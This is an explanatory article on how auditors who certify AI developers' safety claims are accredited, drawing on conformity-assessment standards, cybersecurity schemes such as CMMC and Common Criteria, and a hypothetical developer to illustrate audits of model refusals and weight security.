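# Accrediting the auditors who certify AI systems as safe

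## Developers, auditors and those who check the auditors

AI developers may claim that a model will refuse to help someone build a weapon, or that thieves could not copy it. Outsiders have little means of checking such safety claims. An auditor is a person or firm that examines them against stated criteria and reports whether the developer meets those criteria. Accreditation is an oversight body's formal finding that an auditing firm is competent and impartial in a specified kind of work.

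Demand for AI auditors has grown faster than agreement on who should count as one. On December 3, 2026, US officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, all signatories of a White House accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The pledge is voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

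Nobody has settled who qualifies as an auditor, either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord does not define a qualified assessor or independence and has no rule on conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise through audits of very different rigour. Desai heads a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI audits and would probably profit from stricter entry rules. But her reading fits the account by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, in which the two-page accord requires each company to have an independent external "auditor or evaluator" without describing either further.

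The gap is an old one. *Auditors have a role in Canadian AI governance initiatives*, an article from the years when the EU's AI Act and a Canadian AI bill were still drafts, found that lawmakers were already giving work to private auditors without having defined their qualifications. NTIA, a US government agency, recommended that federal agencies help to write guidelines for AI audits, probably with certifications for the auditors. In September 2026 there was still no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

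### Testing, auditing, certifying, accrediting

Northmere, a hypothetical developer, sells a general-purpose AI model. It claims that the model will not help users produce a dangerous virus and that no single employee can copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run the model elsewhere.

Two international standards organisations maintain the official vocabulary for people who examine such claims for a living, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020). It defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of a thing by following a procedure. For example, a laboratory might send Northmere's model 2,000 fixed requests for help with viruses and count how many it answers. If it answers 14, that result is a pass or a fail only once somebody has set a limit.

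Evaluation is a looser term, and the usual one in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses AI systems or the organisations that run them. Three virologists who spend a fortnight trying to coax help out of the model, using any method they think of, are evaluating it. They may find something alarming even though nobody set a pass mark beforehand.

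An inspector examines a thing and decides whether it meets detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, general ones. At Northmere this could be an engineer who visits the data centre and checks the locks and access settings on the servers that hold the weights. The result generally covers only the items the engineer looked at, as Carnahan and Phelps (2018) point out in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST.

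An audit is broader than an inspection and stricter than an evaluation. The auditor gathers information and evaluates it objectively to find out how far the subject meets specified requirements. ISO/IEC add that these requirements must exist before the audit begins, or the auditor would not know what to collect. If Northmere's policy demands two approvals for every copy of the weights, the audit team samples the copying records, interviews the people who approve copies, and looks for copies that nobody approved. Brundage and colleagues want more from an audit of a leading AI company, which they define as using deep access to non-public information both to check the company's specific claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. In January 2026 they judged that such auditing did not yet exist.

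The difference between an auditor and an evaluator matters in practice because the White House accord accepts either. Northmere could therefore keep its promise by hiring the three virologists, without any pass-or-fail criteria.

Tests, inspections and audits produce evidence. An outside organisation, called a certification body, reviews that evidence and decides whether Northmere meets the requirements. If it decides that Northmere does, it issues a certificate attesting to this, which is called certification. In accreditation, an accreditation body attests that the certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in carrying out specific activities. The word "accredited" in "accredited certificate" therefore describes the firm that issued the certificate, and does not mean that the accreditation body has certified Northmere's model.

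### First, second and third parties

Anyone may test, inspect or audit, but how much weight an outsider should give the result depends on the examiner's position. ISO/IEC classify examiners by their relation to what they examine.

| Party | At Northmere | Name for its favourable statement |
|---|---|---|
| First | Northmere's own safety team, or a consultant who works under its control | Declaration |
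| Second | A hospital group that may buy the model | No standard name |
| Third | A firm that is independent of Northmere and has no interest as a user | Certification |

An outside consultant who audits on Northmere's behalf and under its control still counts as a first party. Regulators who enforce consumer-protection law count as second parties because they represent users' interests.

Northmere's safety team knows the system best, but its employer wants to release the product. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside AI companies to narrow the scope of safety work or sign it off early. The hospital group has good reason to find out how the model handles patient records, but much less reason to pay to find out whether a stranger could use it to make a virus. An outside firm has no product to release, though it usually sees less than the company's own staff.

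Carnahan and Phelps write that self-declaration generally suits cases where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties are adequate and faulty products can be taken off the market. Many household goods fit this description. Self-declaration is poorly suited to an AI model that might help start an epidemic, and recalling a model would not recover stolen weights.

Third-party status does not guarantee that an auditor can be trusted either. ISO/IEC distinguish independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. A firm that takes no orders from Northmere but earns a third of its income there is independent in this sense, but may still be reluctant to give Northmere bad news.

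### The chain of reliance

If the hospital group buys the model because Northmere holds a safety certificate, it relies on the certificate, the auditor that issued it, the body that accredited the auditor, and whoever oversees that body, each of which can fail in a different way.

The hospital may misread the certificate. Every certificate has a scope, and Northmere's might cover control of the weights but not what the model does when a user asks about viruses. Desai warns that customers can mistake such limited findings for a broader endorsement. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element, which cannot give anyone confidence in the pot's electrical safety. Certificates can also become outdated, since Northmere may alter its model a week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues think an audit conclusion about an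 AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Nor does a certificate by itself carry any legal guarantee, so a hospital that comes to harm cannot assume it has a claim against the issuer.

An audit can end in a false pass, a favourable result for something that does not meet the criteria, for several reasons. The auditor may lack the skill to recognise a fault, or may have helped to design the controls it is now examining. It may find the fault but soften the wording when Northmere objects. It may also never get access to the evidence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than an auditor with none, because auditors primarily need access to people.

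The hospital cannot judge the auditor, so it looks for accreditation. An accreditation body assesses the auditing firm's competence, process and results. But accreditation covers only named activities, and a firm accredited to certify office security procedures could display that accreditation on a proposal to examine a language model. The accreditation body's assessors may also know too little about AI to recognise a poor audit. If they recognise one but take no action, the firm keeps its reputation and the hospital is worse off than if it had not looked for accreditation.

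Carnahan and Phelps explain that accreditation bodies attest to their own compliance with ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for such bodies. Accreditation is meant to spare the public from relying on a company's word about itself, yet it ultimately relies on the accreditation body's word about itself. Peer assessment adds some assurance, because staff from similar bodies, who understand the work, evaluate the body's competence. They also know that their own turn will come, which gives them reason to be both thorough and lenient.

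The state can stand at the top instead of the peers, or alongside them. ISO/IEC list government, other public authorities, contracts, market acceptance and scheme owners (those who write the rules of a certification programme) among the possible sources of an accreditation body's authority. A government can compel and punish, which peers cannot. It is less certain that a government can tell a good AI audit from a bad one, because most governments, according to Brundage and colleagues, have trouble recruiting and keeping people with the necessary expertise.

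Everyone in the chain can do honest and skilful work and still mislead the hospital if the standard, which lies outside the chain, is poor. For example, if the standard requires Northmere to have a written policy on viruses but doesn't require the model to follow it, the certificates will be accurate but have very little value.

### Why readers cannot see a bad audit

The hospital sees a certificate and perhaps a summary, but not how many copying records the auditors sampled, whom they interviewed, or which awkward questions they dropped. An audit that took ten weeks of careful work can lead to a certificate with the same wording as one that consisted of two days skimming policy documents.

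Brundage and colleagues argue that publication can only partly solve the problem, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. A full account of where Northmere's safeguards fail would help the people those safeguards are meant to stop. A hospital that had all the evidence, and staff able to interpret it, would hardly need the certificate.

A bad audit may not become apparent with time. If Northmere is a careful company, its certificate will be accurate even if the audit was worthless. If Northmere is careless, years may pass before anyone exploits a weakness in its system, and outsiders may never learn whether a competent auditor would have caught it.

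Brundage and colleagues describe adverse selection among AI developers: responsible companies pay for safety work, less cautious ones make similar claims more cheaply, and customers cannot tell them apart. Audits are supposed to solve this problem, but the same reasoning applies to auditors. If one firm quotes Northmere $500,000 for a thorough audit, another quotes $50,000 for a thin one, and customers treat the two certificates alike, Northmere saves $450,000 by choosing the thin audit. If it has something to hide, it also lowers the risk of discovery. Thorough audit firms then lose the work or learn to be less thorough.

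Auditors' concern for their reputation pushes the other way, and is sometimes enough. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, an independent product-testing organisation, because buyers may avoid goods without a trusted outsider's approval. Reputation presumably works best where faults appear quickly and people can trace them, as when a toaster catches fire. Financial auditing is a less reassuring precedent. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large clients. A careful firm also cannot fully protect its reputation through its own conduct, because a scandal can spread distrust to companies that had no part in it, as happened in China after contaminated milk came to light in 2008.

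This creates a demand for a body to check the auditors, one that can open files the hospital will never see and act on what it finds. Brundage and colleagues call for an "auditor of auditors" and an accreditation programme. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have a stake in how such a programme would turn out, though tighter supervision of their own trade might not always suit them.

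### Why cybersecurity is the main comparison

Cybersecurity certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, or an organisation's way of protecting its systems and data, meets a security standard. One of the most common standards is ISO 27001, which concerns how an organisation manages information security. The certification body compares the organisation's written policies and procedures with the requirements, then keeps auditing whether people follow them. The certificate covers the management of security and does not guarantee that an intruder will never get in. Other schemes include the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the US defence department uses to have its contractors checked, and SOC 2, a report by an accounting firm on a service company's controls.

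Security auditing closely resembles AI auditing. Security auditors examine technical systems that change with every update, and the owners keep many of the details secret because attackers would use them. The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. All of this would be true of Northmere. The two fields also overlap, since theft of a model's weights is a security failure, and Brundage and colleagues include information security among the four kinds of risk that an AI audit should cover. Cybersecurity's version of the virologists' fortnight is penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its systems by any route they can find.

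The comparison has limits. Desai can point to decades of work on standards for competence and independence in financial and security assurance, but nobody has had decades to develop them for the behaviour of AI models. A security auditor can at least check whether a server's settings match an agreed list, while no such list exists yet for much of what people fear from AI.

Security schemes have had to answer four questions about their auditors, and the same questions will apply to whoever the six companies hire this month. The first, competence, is what an auditor must know and be able to do before anyone relies on its findings. The second, independence, is whom it may take money from and what else it may sell to the company it audits. The third, capacity, is whether enough qualified auditors exist to do the work that laws and pledges call for. The fourth, discipline, is who finds out when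 an auditor signs off work it did not do, and whether they have the power to stop it from doing so again.

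## How accreditation works

Most certification schemes rely on accreditation to determine whether an auditor is competent and independent, and they discipline auditors by threatening to withdraw it. Accreditation does not increase auditing capacity and may reduce it. ISO/IEC 17011 defines accreditation as a third party's attestation about an auditing firm that conveys "formal demonstration of its competence to carry out specific conformity assessment tasks". Conformity assessment covers testing, inspection, certification and similar work.

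The accreditation body has not re-examined the certificates the firm issues, and under ISO/IEC rules the firm may not suggest that the body approves of a product or person the firm has certified.

### Accreditation, licences and credentials

People use "accredited", "licensed", "registered" and "certified" loosely, and auditing firms have little reason to correct them. But each status has different checks before an auditor can obtain it and different penalties for bad work.

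| Status | Holder | Check before entry | What the holder can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Auditing firm | Competence, impartiality and consistency in a named kind of work | The right to call itself accredited for some or all of that work |
| Licence | Firm or person | Whatever the law demands, which may include accreditation | Legal permission to do the work |
| Professional registration | Person | Skills, knowledge and experience, against the profession's standards | A place on the register and, in a regulated profession, the right to practise |
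| Professional certification | Person | Mastery of a subject, usually by examination | The credential |
| Trade body membership | Usually a firm | Often only the line of business, a fee and a promise to follow a code | Membership and the use of a logo |

The definitions of the two personal credentials follow the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which gives teaching, dentistry and law as examples of regulated professions. Outside the professions, "registered" may mean only that a firm's name and address are on an official list.

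A firm that loses its accreditation can often stay in business, because accreditation works like a licence only where a law or contract requires it for the work. Some schemes require authorisation as well as accreditation. When atsec, a security testing company, announced that it was the first firm accredited under the EU's scheme for certifying the security of IT products, it could begin evaluations at the "substantial" level of assurance immediately, but it still needed a separate authorisation for the "high" level.

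### From application to withdrawal

Suppose an auditing firm called Tolland wants to certify AI developers such as Northmere against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Tolland applies to an accreditation body and states the scope it wants, which is the set of activities the accreditation would cover.

The accreditation body first considers whether it has people qualified to judge the application. It does not have to employ AI specialists, because ISO/IEC rules allow it to bring in a technical expert, who works under an assessor's responsibility and needs no training as an assessor. The expert may not assess alone, so an assessor who knows little about language models may have to decide how seriously to take the expert's doubts.

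Tolland must also sign a legally enforceable agreement to give the accreditation body access to its premises, staff and records, to report significant changes in its ownership or key personnel, and to pay the body's fees. If it audits on clients' sites, its contracts must oblige those clients to admit the accreditation body's team on request. Northmere would thus be agreeing to admit a second group of outsiders, which a company that guards its model's weights might resist.

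The assessors then read Tolland's procedures, including how it chooses auditors and handles conflicts of interest. They interview staff at its office and check the files of finished audits to see whether the people on each job had the qualifications Tolland's procedures require, and whether the evidence in the file supports the conclusion. A new firm has few files, so the next step matters more for it.

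In a witnessed audit, the accreditation body's assessors watch Tolland's auditors examine a real client. They can see whether the auditors ask for the copying records or accept a manager's description of them. This is good evidence of what the auditors can do but weaker evidence of how they usually work, because they will presumably be most careful when they know they are being watched. ISO/IEC's list of assessment techniques also includes unannounced visits, which would better show how Tolland normally works.

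Because the assessors have spent a week with Tolland's staff, other people make the decision. If they approve, Tolland receives a certificate with its scope attached. IAS (2026), a US accreditation body, issued one in July to Cyber AI Certification Inc. of Hoboken, New Jersey. The certificate confirms that the firm meets the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and the attached scope lists the services it may provide. A customer who read only the firm's name might assume the accreditation covers more AI work than it does. Scopes also change. By November, UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, was on the eighth issue of its *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for PECB, a company that certifies people.

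Changes of method are a particular difficulty in AI, because a firm that had to reapply for every new test would always be behind. ISO/IEC standards allow a "flexible scope", which would let Tolland change its methods within the competence that the accreditation body has confirmed. But the body may not learn that a new method is poor until Tolland has used it on clients.

Accreditation lasts for a fixed cycle, four years in IAS's case, with periodic assessments and a full reassessment at the end. The number of problems assessors find depends heavily on how many files they open. If an audit firm carries out 100 audits in a year and skimps on ten of them, an assessor who picks five files at random has about a 42% chance of drawing at least one of the ten. With 20 files, the chance is about 90%. The assessor would still have to recognise that the audit was inadequate, and a file can look complete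 even if nobody did the work it describes.

When an accreditation body finds something seriously wrong, it can suspend all or part of the accreditation temporarily, permanently reduce its scope, or withdraw it altogether. Tolland must then tell the affected clients without undue delay. Accreditation bodies' record of using these powers includes some serious failures.

Under ISO/IEC's definitions, anyone may complain to an accreditation body about an auditor, but only the auditing firm can appeal a decision that went against it. A hospital that thinks Tolland should have lost its accreditation can therefore complain and expect a response, but it cannot appeal if the body decides to do nothing.

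### The standards for each kind of auditor

Tolland would need to meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, because it certifies management systems. Auditors who do other kinds of work need to meet other standards, so a customer who knows which standard applies can tell roughly what the auditor looked at.

| Standard | Who must meet it | Example of their work at Northmere |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | None directly; they assess the firms below |
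| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Auditing how Northmere decides who may copy the weights |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Certifying one version of the model |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Sending the model 2,000 requests and counting the answers |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Checking the access settings on particular servers |
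| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifiers of people | Examining the auditors whom Northmere hires |

A certifier of management systems checks whether Northmere has sensible procedures and follows them. Northmere may pass even if its model will help someone make a virus. Certifiers under 17021-1 return at least once a year for a surveillance audit and renew the certificate every three years. This schedule suits office procedures better than software that changes weekly.

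Product certification addresses the public's worries more directly, since the certifier makes a statement about the product itself. It needs a clearly defined product and clear requirements, and industrial security has both. According to *Fully accredited cyber certification for security consultant* (2026), the US accreditation body A2LA accredited Perseus Information Security Consulting under 17065 to certify industrial control systems against a published series of security standards. For a language model, the certifier would have to say which version the certificate covers and what happens to the certificate after an update.

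A laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 has a narrower job. It must show that its methods suit their purpose and that its results are valid, but it need not decide whether 14 dangerous answers out of 2,000 is acceptable. An accredited laboratory could therefore measure Northmere's model very well without anyone certifying the model as safe.

All of these standards are generic, so a firm that certifies factory quality systems works under the same standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, as one that certifies AI management systems. ISO and IEC add requirements for particular fields, and ISO/IEC 42006 contains those for firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

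### Who checks the accreditation bodies

Accreditation bodies check each other through what the European Union (2021) calls peer evaluation. A body that passes can join a mutual recognition arrangement, whose members treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. Without such an arrangement, an exporter might need a separate certificate in every country where it sells.

Two world organisations used to run the recognition arrangements for accreditation. ILAC mainly covered laboratories and inspection bodies, and IAF covered certifiers. On January 1, 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over the work of both. It brings together accreditation bodies and other interested organisations from 142 countries and has one recognition arrangement in place of the earlier two, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*.

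Regional groups do much of the evaluation of national accreditation bodies. In the Americas, a national body must first satisfy the other bodies in its region, and the regional group is itself evaluated every four years (IAAC, *International recognition*). Each field is recognised separately, so a body with an excellent reputation for assessing laboratories may not be recognised for accrediting certifiers. In the first half of 2026, for example, the European group recognised Austria's accreditation body for two more fields, one of them the accreditation of organisations that produce reference materials for laboratories (European co-operation for Accreditation, *EA Report to Global ACI and REGIONS June 2026*, 2026).

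The arrangement has no legal force of its own. DAkkS, the German accreditation body, says it leads to mutual recognition only if a state refers to it in law or the parties to a voluntary scheme refer to it in a contract. In Germany, the economics ministry even had the authority to decide whether DAkkS should join Global ACI.

### One accreditation body or several

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), each member state appoints a single national accreditation body. A firm must normally apply to the body in its own country and may apply abroad only in limited cases, such as when its national body does not cover the activity. These rules aim to keep accreditation out of the market. The European Commission's *Activities of accreditation bodies that are not accreditation* (2014) sets out what else these bodies may do without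 becoming commercial or competing with others.

The United States has several accreditation bodies that compete for customers, including IAS, A2LA and ANAB. ANAB accredits firms that certify organisations against the AI management standard. If ANAB asks Tolland awkward questions, Tolland can take its application and fees to a competitor.

This gives accreditation bodies a reason to be lenient with applicants, much like the reason auditors have to be lenient with developers. Mutual recognition may make it worse, because Tolland's clients are supposed to treat accreditation from any member as equivalent and so have little reason to reward the strictest. Peer evaluation limits how far standards can fall, but it leaves much to judgement, such as how many files to open or how long to watch an audit. The requirements for AI are still vague, which leaves more room for leniency than in, say, the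 calibration of scales.

A monopoly has drawbacks too. A sole accreditation body can be slow to take on a new field, and a firm that it wrongly refuses has no other body to apply to. Competing bodies might win business by hiring better AI experts.

European accreditation bodies are confident that their system is better. European co-operation for Accreditation's *Position on the revision of Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 on accreditation* (2025) argues for keeping a single non-profit body in each country, subject to compulsory peer evaluation, and credits this system with more than a decade of confidence in certificates. The association represents the bodies that hold these monopolies. The European Commission (2013) has also described some of the EU's requirements as more rigorous than the international standards, but strict rules for accreditation bodies do not prove that those bodies are strict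 with auditors. The argument that competition weakens accreditation is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about incentives, and there seems to be no study comparing how often monopoly and competing bodies refuse or suspend similar firms.

### The CMMC chain

The US defence department allows only one accreditation body at a time for CMMC, a programme meant to protect sensitive but unclassified information on contractors' computers (eCFR, *§ 170.8 Accreditation Body*). That body is the Cyber AB, a private non-profit organisation. It works for the department under a no-cost contract, so its income has to come from elsewhere, and federal regulations require it to show the department its plans for fees and other revenue.

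The accreditation chain runs from the department to the Cyber AB, then to private assessment firms called C3PAOs, and then to the assessors those firms send to contractors. Each goes through different checks.

An office in the department monitors the Cyber AB and may review its decisions. The Cyber AB must also comply with ISO/IEC 17011 and pass a peer assessment by other members of ILAC's recognition arrangement, both within 24 months of the department's approval.

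The eCFR's *§ 170.9 CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* sets unusually concrete requirements for assessment firms. Government assessors examine the firm's own computer security. The government also looks into foreign ownership and investigates the backgrounds of staff who take part in assessments. Every assessment team needs at least two certified assessors, one of them qualified to lead. A certified assessor from outside the team observes and reviews each assessment. The firm keeps its working papers for six years. A contractor that disputes a result can appeal to the firm and then to the Cyber AB.

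Individual assessors hold personal certificates. ISACA, a professional association, took over issuing them, with the handover due by April 1, 2026. The Cyber AB must ensure that the organisation issuing them meets ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people.

Accreditation came late. The Cyber AB's original contract required it to comply with ISO/IEC 17011 by October 31, 2022, Inside Cybersecurity reported. According to its undated web page *General Accreditation*, the Cyber AB is still seeking recognition under that standard and plans to accredit assessment firms once it is recognised. In the meantime, the rule let it "authorise" assessment firms, which then had 27 months to meet ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies.

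The first firm was accredited on July 13, 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Cybersec Investments Becomes First Accredited CMMC C3PAO* (2026), which summarises a company announcement. On the same day, the Department of War, as the defence department is now called, suspended the phase of the programme that would have made these firms' assessments compulsory, according to its *About CMMC*. On November 10, the day that phase should have begun, Redspin (2026) announced that it was among the first accredited firms.

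Provisional authorisation let the programme start years before full accreditation was ready, and a new AI scheme would probably need something similar. But it was a weaker check than it might appear, because the government's examination of a firm's own computers showed that the firm could protect a client's data, not that it was good at assessing others.

When accreditation finally began, the Cyber AB shared the work with ANAB, which agreed to carry out the assessments and surveillance visits (ANAB, 2025). A committee of the Cyber AB makes the decisions. The arrangement gave the Cyber AB, a young organisation, access to experienced assessors. The committee also learns about the assessment firms largely from ANAB's reports.

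The federal rule is also becoming outdated, because it still cites the 2012 editions of 17020 and 17024. ANAB (2026) reported new editions of both in April, the first since 2012. Citing a specific edition in law makes the requirement exact, but the regulator must amend the law to adopt a newer edition.

### Common Criteria laboratories

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, such as firewalls and smart cards. In the United States, private laboratories evaluate the products. NVLAP, a programme of the standards agency NIST, accredits the laboratories. A separate government programme, NIAP, runs the national certification scheme and reviews each evaluation.

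A laboratory's route to accreditation resembles Tolland's. Lazarus Alliance's *Understanding NVLAP Common Criteria Testing* describes how NVLAP reads the laboratory's documents, visits its premises and watches staff perform tests. Laboratories must also take part in proficiency testing, which in most fields means testing a supplied sample and comparing the result with those of other laboratories. A chemist can divide one water sample among 20 laboratories, but a product evaluation that takes months is too expensive to repeat 20 times. According to NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP*, Common Criteria laboratories must instead complete a commercial evaluation every year under NIAP's oversight, and NIAP assigns points for the problems it finds.

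Such a review is worth little if the reviewer sees only the conclusion. An older NIST checklist required laboratories to keep enough evidence for an independent body to work out what the evaluators had done for each unit of work and to agree with their verdict. This evidence included the evaluators' notebooks, so a laboratory that recorded a pass without doing the test would also have had to fake the notes.

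The main difference from ordinary accreditation is that the government has someone with technical knowledge review every evaluation, rather than a sample. If a laboratory skimped on one evaluation in ten, an assessor who opened only five of the files might miss it.

The UK government cites a 2021 survey in which Common Criteria certification took six months to a year on average, and many companies avoided it because of the cost. Government review is only one cause of the delay. If certifying an AI model took a year, its developer might have replaced it by then.

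The number of audits matters too. ISACA expects CMMC to affect more than 200,000 organisations, too many for any government office to study every assessment. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and a government office with the right specialists could read every audit of those six in full. In this respect, the most advanced AI developers are more like Common Criteria products than defence contractors.

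### Recognising people, processes or firms

The UK government's September 2025 roadmap compares three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance, its term for services that measure and communicate how trustworthy AI systems are. The first is to certify or register the people who do the work, which is where the government prefers to start. The second is to certify the processes they use, such as a method for testing whether a model is biased. The third is to accredit their firms.

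The UK's AI assurance market was a mix of some 524 companies, which together contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Several certificates in AI assurance were on sale, but their quality was hard to judge, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

The government objects to certifying processes mainly because it thinks it is too early. Good practice is still emerging, and a certificate could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. It could also discourage firms from improving a method once they had paid to have it certified. Many AI audits are custom-made and combine several processes, so a customer would struggle to know what a certificate for a single process was worth. The cost of certification would fall hardest on small firms.

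Accreditation of firms has similar problems. Their services vary so much that general requirements would be hard to write, and few standards exist for accredited firms to apply. UKAS was running a pilot for certifiers of AI management systems when the roadmap was published, but the government considered such efforts limited in scope.

One argument for accrediting individuals is demand. BCS, the British professional body for IT, had called for a register of AI assurance professionals, and assurance firms reported trouble finding staff with the right mix of technical and legal knowledge. A recognised qualification would help firms show that their employees know the subject and would give newcomers a way into the field. The UK Cyber Security Council, which set professional standards for cyber security, offered a model. The government planned to start with a consortium that would write a voluntary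 code of ethics and a skills framework in its first year, rather than create a regulated profession immediately. Certification or registration would come later, perhaps starting with auditors.

The government's preference for certifying individual auditors is reasonable as a first step, but its reasons against the other two routes also apply to this one. An examination needs a syllabus, and if experts do not agree on how to audit an AI model, they will have trouble agreeing on what an AI auditor should know. A personal certificate also has no effect on how many days a firm allows for an audit, or on whether a partner overrules an auditor who wants to fail a large client. An accreditation body can at least look into both. However, an auditor who could lose a credential may be more willing to refuse to sign.

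Both people and organisations can be recognised, because an accreditation body can accredit an organisation that certifies people. PECB (2026) announced in August that it was the first to obtain UKAS accreditation for certifying lead auditors and implementers of the AI management standard. This fills part of the gap the government described a year earlier, but the certificates concern how organisations manage AI and do not show that the holder can test a dangerous model.

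### Where the checking ends

An obvious objection to accreditation is that the chain of checkers could go on forever. If Northmere needs an auditor because nobody should take its word, and the auditor needs an accreditation body for the same reason, then the accreditation body needs a checker too. Any stopping point looks arbitrary, and people have to take the last checker on trust.

Accreditation bodies hold one another accountable through peer evaluation. This does not protect against a mistake that all of them share. If they all know too little about AI, they can evaluate one another conscientiously and still find nothing wrong.

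The EU has chosen to end the chain of checks at accreditation, which the European Commission's 2013 paper calls the "last level of control" over technical competence. Each national accreditation body is backed by a public authority. Where the law calls for auditors, the EU prefers accreditation as evidence of their competence, but it allows national authorities to evaluate them directly instead.

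Appointing a final authority doesn't make it competent. CMMC has a better answer, the back-check, which is a second examination of the same subject. Under eCFR's *Government Roles and Responsibilities*, if someone casts doubt on a contractor's certificate, the defence department may send its own assessors to examine the contractor's computers directly instead of relying on the accreditation chain. If they find that the contractor doesn't meet the requirements, their result overrides the certificate.

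An auditor's record can be compared with the facts, so trust in an auditor doesn't have to come from someone higher up, as the objection assumes. Suppose an auditor misses a certain fault 20% of the time, and a second examiner, starting from scratch, misses it equally often. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if the second examiner only reads the first one's file, they can't catch a fault that isn't in it. An occasional fresh examination of the AI system is therefore worth much more than even three more layers of supervisors who only read files.

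The chain can reasonably end with someone who can take that fresh look and who would suffer from a false pass. The defence department meets both conditions, since thieves would take its information from a careless contractor. Even so, an authority at the top can decide that it wants less checking, as the department did in July. For AI models, both conditions are harder to meet at once. The hospital group would suffer if Northmere's certificate were wrong, but it cannot examine the model. A government would suffer too, and could insist on an examination if it employs people who can carry one out.

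## What an AI auditor must be able to do

A competent auditor reliably fails systems that do not meet the criteria, passes those that do, and can point to the evidence for each verdict. A credential shows only that its holder sat an examination, took a course or spent some years in the field. One of Northmere's virologists, who has never audited anything, might see at once that an answer from the model would save someone months of work on a virus, while a colleague with three auditing certificates might mistake the same answer for ordinary textbook material.

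Buyers rely on credentials because they seldom learn how often an auditor is right. Even an auditor with a long and respected career may never have had its mistakes counted. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that AI auditing also lacks the established tools, measures and expertise of financial, healthcare and software auditing.

### Why one person rarely has all the skills

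Checking Northmere's claims about viruses and about its weights takes at least four skills.

An audit needs someone to test the model, and that person must know how many times to make each request and how many variations to try. Language models can answer the same request differently each time, and a synonym or spelling mistake may also change the answer. If a request draws a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts, a tester who makes 50 attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing none.

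Checking the claim about the weights requires someone who understands computer security well enough to look for ways of copying them that Northmere's policy doesn't cover, such as backups. It also requires someone who can judge internal controls and evidence, which is closer to accountancy. That person would ask who can edit the copying records, whether the auditor or a manager chose the sample, and whether the two approvers ever refuse a request.

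Finally, the team needs experts in the harm being tested for. If the model gives 14 worrying answers, only a specialist can tell whether they contain anything a student could not find in a library.

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on interviews with 15 people with experience of AI auditing, model evaluation, standards or training. They named technical knowledge, law and policy, and risk management as the core areas. Law matters because somebody has to turn a legal requirement into something a tester can measure. The interviewees doubted that any one person would know all three areas in depth, and preferred a team of specialists to generalists who knew a little of each. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, came to much the same view in *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*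 (2025).

The skills also vary with the type of system. One interviewee thought that about 80% of the practices for evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, fall outside those used for existing generative models. Someone who was good at testing chatbots two years ago may therefore be a beginner at testing Northmere's current products.

A team of specialists can still miss problems that no single speciality covers. The virologist may judge every answer correctly without knowing that the tester asked only in English. Other faults appear only when the model is in use. The hospital group might connect Northmere's model to software that shortens long answers and cuts off the warnings at the end. No test of the model alone would reveal this.

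For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for research on audits that cover the connections between an AI system's parts, its users and other systems, and kept 58. Only 26 of the 58 used the word "auditor", and most of those did not indicate the auditor's position, qualifications or skills. In 38, several roles shared the work, with an average of three per document. Developers, outside experts and ordinary users all appeared as auditors, and it was often unclear who led the audit or was responsible for its conclusion. In aerospace, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete training in the industry's quality standard.

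These findings reflect researchers' writing more than the audits paying clients get. About two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method without applying an existing one, and the search ended in November 2024. The review still shows that early research on the subject gave scheme owners little help in deciding who should be allowed to audit.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of auditors

In July 2025, ISO and IEC published more specific requirements in ISO/IEC 42006, which applies to certification bodies, such as Tolland, when they certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. ISO/IEC 42006 places no duties on Northmere, and it is voluntary unless an accreditation body, a contract or a law requires it. BSI (2025), which publishes the British edition, presented it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI also sells certification against ISO/IEC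 42001, so it would gain if customers avoided those providers.

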